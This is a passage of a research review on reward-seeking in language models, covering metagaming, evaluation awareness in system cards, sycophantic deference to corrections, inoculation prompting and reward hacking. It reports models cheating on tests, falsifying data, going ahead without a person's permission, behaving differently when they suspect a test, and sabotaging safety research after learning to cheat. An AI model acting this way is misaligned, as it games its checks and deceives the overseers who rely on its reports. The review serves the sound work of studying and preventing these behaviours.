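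One critic of this research accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but only in some situations. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model the evaluation group METR had tested with its standard set-up. Yet the critic, who discusses software design with it every day, says it gives good advice and doesn't look for an answer key. A model that sought reward everywhere would waste most of its effort in such a conversation, which has no grader to satisfy.

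The critic argues that models behave differently when a task looks graded, meaning it has a fixed goal, an automatic score and no person present. An informal comparison supports this. When the critic gave a model a number to maximise, it fixated on the number and found solutions that were useless in every other way. Its solutions were much better when the critic presented the same criteria as a description of what was wanted.

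The critic also distinguishes the pursuit of reward, which adapts to what the model learns, from reflexes, which don't. Many of the annoying habits that training seems to have left in models, such as stock phrases, look like reflexes. A user can convince a model that a phrase is unwelcome, and the model will still use it again. A model trying to please that user, or a grader standing in for the user, would stop.

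By this standard, the behaviour Højmark and colleagues found in o3 was not a reflex, because the late checkpoint's behaviour changed with its beliefs. But the finding is compatible with most of the objection. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, and suggest that a model might reason about graders in programming tasks while relying on simpler habits in conversation.

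A researcher who worked on the metagaming study replied that models cheat fairly often in everyday programming, so the critic's experience may not be typical. Others suggested that the important difference is how long a model works alone. Graded tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while in a design discussion the user can object every few minutes. Ordinary helpfulness may also come from reinforcement learning. If a grader applies many criteria that are hard to guess, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user asked. One way to test these explanations is to add a visible score to a short, supervised task. The score should cause trouble if the critic is right, but matter little if the cause is the length of unsupervised work.

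The critic also objects to the concept of metagaming itself. A person who sets a task may want the model to think about how its work will be judged, or may consider that cheating, and it is often unclear from the prompt which applies. Working out what counts as a good answer is part of doing any job well. The OpenAI researcher agreed that the concept is crude, and the study had already said that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. This is a good reason to give more weight to contrastive tests, where a model has to choose between the grader and someone else, than to counts of how often it mentions a grader.

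### What the system cards add

Developers publish a system card, a report on safety testing, when they release a major model. The 2026 cards mostly show models behaving better but also showing more awareness of being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet but mentioned being evaluated significantly more often.

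OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detail. OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Leaving out every task on which either model showed such awareness hardly changed the comparison, with Astra still having about 57% fewer serious cases. The awareness Astra expressed therefore can't account for the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

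Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found that 41.1% of the model's outputs at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given this level of awareness and only three days of testing.

Evidence from inside a model avoids some of this difficulty. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and those that were harder. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation therefore affected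 behaviour during training, though the model may have earned some of the lost reward by honestly trying to meet the grader's requirements.

### Right and wrong corrections

A model that follows its grader could still accept every correction if it expects to be rewarded for doing so. A test of whether it values correction therefore has to include wrong corrections. In the earlier table of rewards for corrections, a model that always gives way can receive as much reward as one that objects first, so training may not teach it the difference between the two behaviors.

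*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested true and false corrections on factual questions. In 115 cases, a model had adopted a false answer under pressure, and the researchers then made a true or false claim about the answer, sometimes with verified evidence. In another 115 cases, the model's answer was right to begin with and the correction was false.

| Starting answer | What the model was told | Right answers afterwards |
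|---|---|---|
| False | A true correction, without evidence | 108 of 115 |
| False | Nothing new: the original question again | 108 of 115 |
| False | A false correction, with evidence for the truth | 24 of 115 |
| Right | A false correction, with evidence for the truth | 22 of 115 |

After a true correction, the models gave the right answer 94% of the time (top row), but they did just as well when simply asked again. They still had access to the right answer, and there is no sign that the correction taught them anything. By contrast, the models kept only 19% of their right answers after a false correction, even though the evidence in front of them contradicted it. They did not necessarily adopt the false claim in the other 81% of cases, because the strict scoring may have counted some hedged answers as failures.

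A fairer measure than the rate of acceptance is

discrimination = share of right corrections accepted − share of wrong corrections accepted

Like J, the index of a grader's accuracy, this difference is zero for a model that accepts everything and for one that accepts nothing. The figures above give a difference of about 13 points (94% − 81%) if every answer that was no longer right counts as an acceptance. This is only a rough estimate because the two groups of cases started from different answers.

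The correction tests varied whether a claim was true and whether evidence came with it, so they don't show how much the speaker's identity or confidence matters. As in the off-switch game, a model that treats corrections as evidence should weigh them by how often the speaker is right. If bosses and confident speakers are no more accurate than other people, a model that defers more to them is responding to something other than evidence.

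A model's objection also helps only if the user notices it. If the model buries its doubt in a long, agreeable answer, the user has little chance to reconsider. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) concludes that models respond to users' factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively. For part of the study, the researchers showed people real model responses to false statements. At least one model had failed to challenge each statement when asked to verify it.

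Even perfect discrimination wouldn't show that a model values correction, because valuing correction also means seeking it when nobody else has noticed a mistake. Apollo's simulated research task provides some evidence about whether Astra does this. Astra falsified data labels much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol (17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100). But in some follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims to a person or withheld a correction of what it had falsified earlier.

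OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found something similar in simulated hacking exercises. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions, but it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. Asking for permission invites correction only if the model waits for the answer. Astra also considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it may behave differently on real systems.

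### An experiment that would decide the matter

The evidence on reward-seeking and the evidence on correction come from different models, and neither set of experiments controlled how often the training feedback was wrong. To connect reward-seeking, correction and feedback errors, a decisive experiment would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with graders that differ only in their mistakes. It would then test how each copy responds to correction when no reward depends on the response.

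The copies might include one with an accurate grader, two whose graders make random mistakes on 10% and 30% of outputs, and two whose graders make mistakes at the same rates but always of one recognisable kind. Every copy would need the same instructions, since the way developers describe a bad reward can change what a model learns from it. The training should include corrections from raters, some of them wrong, because a model can't learn to value corrections if it never receives any. Noisy rewards also slow learning, so the researchers should compare the copies when they are equally good at the tasks. Otherwise a copy might accept more corrections because it knows less.

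The tests would then cover three kinds of behaviour:

- **Accepting correction.** A person challenges right and wrong answers equally often, and the researchers measure discrimination. They also vary who the person is, how confident they sound and how often they have been right before.
- **Seeking correction.** The model comes across a bug in work that a person has already approved. The researchers count how often it reports the bug without being asked.
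- **Following the grader.** The researchers train further copies on documents about what the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did, and measure the gap.

A model told that nothing depends on its response may not believe it, but the contrastive method offers a way round this. One set of copies could learn from documents that graders reward models for reporting their own mistakes and that users would rather not hear about them, and another set could learn the reverse. A model that reports its bugs only when graders reward it is seeking reward, and one that reports them only when users want to know is serving users. If it reports them equally often in both cases, neither motive explains the behaviour, which could instead come from a fixed habit or from valuing correction. Training the model only on programs and then testing it on essays or financial records would help to separate those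 two explanations, since a narrow habit is less likely to carry over.

The four views lead to different expectations:

| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes only slow learning | Copies trained with random mistakes act like the copy with an accurate grader once they are equally skilled |
| Mistakes teach a model to predict its raters | Mistakes that follow a pattern increase reward-seeking, and the model stops reporting bugs when it expects no reward for it |
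| A model can come to value being corrected | The model keeps reporting bugs despite some wrong corrections in training, as long as acting on corrections usually paid |
| Corrections are evidence about what people want | The model gives less weight to people who have often been wrong, and asks when an answer could change its decision |

Standard training gives little reason to expect the result in the last row, so finding it would be a surprise worth explaining.

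The experiment would be expensive mainly because it needs repeated training runs. Detecting a rise in unprompted bug reports from 10% to 15%, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 700 test conversations per model, which is cheap. But two runs with identical graders can produce models that behave differently because of chance in training, and researchers can't measure that variation by testing a single model more. Five runs for each of the five graders would mean training 25 models before any training on documents.

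Existing work supplies several parts of the experiment. Rad and colleagues and Egashira and colleagues have shown how to control a grader's mistakes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes the extreme case of training models on random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, but it examines what the models can do, not how they respond to people. Højmark and colleagues have shown how to measure whether a model follows its grader. Their method could answer a narrower question on its own if someone applied it to two copies of gpt-oss-120b, one trained with tests it could edit and the other with tests it couldn't. If only the first became more reward-seeking, the cause would be the flaw in the grader rather than practice at being graded.

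## Whether the same wrong rewards can teach a different lesson

What a model learns can depend on the wording of its training prompts as well as on which outputs the grader rewards. Several experiments since 2025 have tested this by keeping the flawed examples or rewards and changing only what the prompt says about them. The wording often had a large effect, and in one experiment, changing the prompt made a model cheat more after training on only honest answers.

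### Asking for the mistake in advance

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method for developers who expect their training data to teach an unwanted behaviour. They add an instruction asking for the behaviour to the training prompts, and leave it out when people use the model. In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 learned from maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. With ordinary prompts, it picked up both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, though often still in capitals.

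The likely explanation is that training changes a model less when the model would have produced the example anyway. The instruction already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, so it learns little about Spanish from the examples, but it still learns to use capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating on tests. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by returning the expected value, without solving the general problem. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the model later cheated less than a model trained with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. The examples had probably taught it Python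 syntax and how to follow instructions. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to write C#, worked much worse.

Both papers used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. This is like giving every example the same positive reward, but it leaves out the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

Wichers and colleagues also propose a rough formula for how much of a behaviour the model will pick up:

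change in ordinary use = k × (rate in the examples − the untrained model's rate when asked)

The share of what the model learns under the training prompt that carries over to ordinary prompts is k. Suppose all the examples cheat, and the untrained model cheats 5% of the time on ordinary prompts and 80% of the time when asked. Training raises cheating when asked by 20 points, to 100%. If k is 0.9, cheating on ordinary prompts rises by 18 points, to 23%. With an instruction that gets the untrained model to cheat only 20% of the time, cheating on ordinary prompts would rise to 77%. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training by checking how strongly each brings out the behaviour. In the four settings where this check worked, its results correlated with the instruction's benefit at between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed for the Qwen model, which did not follow the instructions before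 training.

The formula also applies to good traits. In one test, the examples were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning either trait, because its playful answers already tended to be empathetic. Similarly, an instruction to agree with users might stop a model from learning to accept sound corrections, since both involve deferring to the user.

In another experiment, the result depended on the exact wording of the training prompts. A small Gemma model learned from conversations in which a user proposed an answer to a maths problem and the model praised and confirmed it. The user was always right in training, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made it do this less, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Adding instructions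 to praise the user reduced the model's praise but did little to stop it confirming wrong answers.

### Permission to cheat during reinforcement learning

In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a model could cheat on. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. This spread from one narrow fault to many others is called emergent misalignment. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but were much less misaligned elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the reduction at 75% to 90% and note that Anthropic has since used the method to train its Claude models.

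Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. When they didn't give it permission to cheat, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, which included a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. When they told the model in the prompt that cheating was "considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same as models that never learned to.

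Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea before the reinforcement learning began, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model seemed to accept this, since it spoke well of cheating, defended that opinion in debate and approved of its own cheats. But after reinforcement learning with no permission to cheat in the prompt, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had read no documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misalignment. Documents that created a new association between cheating and particular ethical opinions did steer later training as intended. A model can state a belief about its training without learning from the training as though the belief were true.

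The prompt isn't guaranteed to help, either. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable improvement in the models it tested. Permission to cheat can also make a model learn to cheat sooner, so developers may have to accept more cheating in training to get better behavior elsewhere.

### How the behaviour comes back

Inoculation can leave a model with the unwanted behaviour and a cue that triggers it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models trained this way exploited a faulty test nearly 100% of the time when given the training instruction and almost never without it.

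Prompts that only resemble the training instruction can also trigger the learned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary answers, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When given no system prompt, models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, while most of those trained with it rarely or never did. When given the instruction, the models trained with it did so almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of its words. Results varied widely between training runs, and a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behavior when training used a different instruction.

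The model had not written the Hitler answers itself, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. To get closer to that case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false trivia answers written either by the model itself or by another model. When they later repeated the training instruction, the model still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the trivia answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had.

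Including written reasoning in the examples also seemed to help. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the examples came from a reasoning model and included its reasoning. It fell to 6.3% when the researchers kept only the final answers, so the reasoning itself accounts for a small part of the drop. Dubiński and colleagues also think inoculation works better for test-cheating than for a Nazi persona because a model associates cheating less strongly with being bad in general.

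In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) try to remove the cue by replacing the English instruction with an invented word that the model learns beforehand and that users cannot type. They compare this with ordinary inoculation with some clean examples added. The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Behaviour and prompt | No inoculation | English instruction | Invented word |
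|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats on tests, without being asked | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Cheats on tests, when a user types the instruction or something close to it | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Confirms a user's wrong answer, without being asked | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |

The invented word brought cheating on request down to about the untrained model's rate (31.5%), but it barely reduced false agreement. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method makes a behaviour hard for users to trigger but doesn't remove it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why odd prompts can still bring a behaviour back. The prompts that brought it back most strongly tended to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, even when their wording was different.

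Inoculation resembles the experiments with simulated users, where a model learned to encourage gambling only for people described in their notes as liking red. In both cases, training attached a bad behaviour to a cue, but developers who use inoculation choose the cue and then try to keep it out of ordinary use.

### Telling the model how its rater is biased

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description to each training prompt of the bias of whoever is judging the answer. When people later use the model, the prompt says that the judge is unbiased. The method is meant to teach the model how feedback depends on the judge, so that it can work out what a better judge would reward. Inoculation instead tries to stop what the model learned from bad feedback from carrying over to later use.

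With this method, developers deliberately train a model to predict particular raters. If they knew that one rater never tested programs on an empty list, they could say so in that rater's prompts, and then tell the finished model that its judge tests every input. Harris and colleagues argue that describing how feedback goes wrong is easier than giving correct feedback. But developers can describe only the faults they know about.

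In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned from political articles written from one of four perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. One version of the model saw each article with the correct description of its perspective, one with a randomly chosen description, and one with no description. Another language model then judged whether each version treated opposing political requests even-handedly.

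| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the articles | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with random descriptions | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The correct descriptions restored a little under half of the even-handedness lost to the biased articles. The untrained model was still the most even-handed, though it refused more often. A developer who cared only about even-handedness would have done better to skip this training, so the method is useful mainly when the model can also learn something useful from the flawed data. The judge was from the same model family as the model that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores.

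The second experiment used reinforcement learning. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether it was correct. About half of the proposed answers were wrong. The reward depended on a number s, which measured how much the simulated rater liked agreement:

| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |
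| Right | "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. The researchers then set the level to 0%, a value that had not appeared in training.

False agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with random labels. Accuracy rose to 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels. The false agreement rates appear to be shares of all verdicts, because each rate and its matching accuracy add up to nearly 100%. If so, the model trained without labels agreed with almost every wrong answer, as the untrained model had.

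The average of 21.6% combines two different outcomes. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the label, while in the other three it kept its original habit of agreeing. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%.

The rewards help explain both the success and its limits. The average value of s was 1, so a model that wasn't shown the label got the same average reward for confirming a wrong answer as for rejecting it. This put no pressure on its existing tendency to agree. A model that was shown the label got more reward for rejecting wrong answers whenever s was below 1, as it was in half of the training examples. Training had already rewarded honesty under labels from 33% to 67%, so generalising to an unseen label was a fairly small step. It would be harder to generalise from raters who always reward the same mistake to one who never does.

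The trained model also agreed with wrong answers more often as the label described a more suggestible rater. Anyone who can change the label can therefore bring the flattery back, and a model that has learned to look for descriptions of its judge might also respond to other clues about who is reading. Harris and colleagues also worry that a model may treat an implausible label as a description of some real evaluator and behave as that evaluator would like. They think a model would usually take the label at face value to some extent, but consider the question open.

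### Honest answers that taught cheating

A model can also learn a bad habit from correct labels. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. To pass that test, the model had to add a special case to its program just for that test's input. A system prompt encouraged the model to do this if necessary, and it did so 28% of the time.

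The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest ones, using another model to check them and reading many themselves. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 remaining answers, without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating. The model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the system prompt during training, the same answers made the model cheat less.

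The answers included written reasoning, and the researchers had filtered only the final programs. About half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect tests and then wrote a correct program. Training strengthens both parts of such an answer, as the probability of the whole shows:

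log π(reasoning and program | prompt) = log π(reasoning | prompt) + log π(program | prompt and reasoning)

The first term can make the model think about cheating more often, while the second makes it less likely to cheat once it does. Suppose a model considers cheating on 10% of problems and goes through with it half the time, so it cheats on 5%. If training makes it consider cheating on 40% of problems but go through with it only a quarter of the time, it cheats on 10%. A model that already considered cheating on 90% of problems could hardly consider it more often, so the same training would mostly reduce its cheating. Results from other models fit this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the system prompt made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates of cheating, cheat less. All of these models still cheated more than copies trained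 with the prompt left in.

The result fits well with inoculation, because in both cases a model trained on the same answers cheated more afterwards if its training prompt had not mentioned cheating. With inoculation, the instruction explains the cheating in the answers. Here, the instruction had been removed, so nothing in the prompt explained the model's reasoning about passing faulty tests, and the model learned to reason that way without being asked.

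Part of the effect may arise because a model can pass on a habit to copies of itself through patterns in its text that readers don't notice. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the answers, but it also appeared in the other models, so this can't fully explain it. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a model on the programs alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered. The experiment also used supervised training on a small dataset, with different prompts for writing the answers and for learning from them. Azarbal and colleagues think the mechanism in their experiment is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

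### Whether wording changes what training selects for

These results can be consistent with Wentworth's argument that training favours whatever earns the most reward, because changing the prompt can also change which policies earn the most. Suppose a model can pass a faulty test only by cheating, and it gets a reward of 1 for passing.

| Policy | Ordinary training prompt | Prompt that asks for cheating |
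|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats only when asked | 0 | 1 |
| Never cheats | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary prompt, only the model that always cheats earns the reward, but with the second prompt, a model that cheats only when asked earns just as much, so the reward no longer favours either. Inoculation therefore removes some of the pressure towards a bad policy, but it doesn't show that a good policy could persist under that pressure. Developers also have to know about a mistake in advance, because they won't think to ask for programs that fail on empty lists if they don't know that raters overlook them.

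The experiment with honest answers is harder to interpret. The researchers selected answers only by their final programs, and a model that never considered cheating could have written those programs just as well. But training also reinforced the accompanying reasoning, which such a model would have been less likely to write. Turner sees the result as support for his and Pope's claim that rewards strengthen the thinking that leads to an output. One commenter points out that this combines two claims. Training clearly makes the written reasoning in an example more likely, but it may not strengthen the internal process that first produced that reasoning, because a different process could be the easiest way to make the same words more likely. The experiment supports the first claim much more directly than the second. Another commenter expects that longer training on honest answers would eventually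 reduce cheating, in which case the selection of answers would still determine the model's behavior in the end.

The reasons a model gives while earning a reward can affect what it learns, which is encouraging for the view that models can come to value correction. If a model is rewarded for accepting sound objections, its reasoning might help determine whether it learns to check objections or just to give in to them. None of these experiments tested this, or measured whether a model sought correction when no reward depended on it. Inoculated models mostly learned when to cheat, and Harris and colleagues' models learned whom to agree with.

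Evaluation-conditioned training comes closer to treating corrections as evidence, because the model has information about how far to trust each judgement. A machine in an assistance game would use that information to work out what people want, but Harris and colleagues' model used it to predict what the described rater would reward. It gave honest answers because the last rater described to it did not like flattery.
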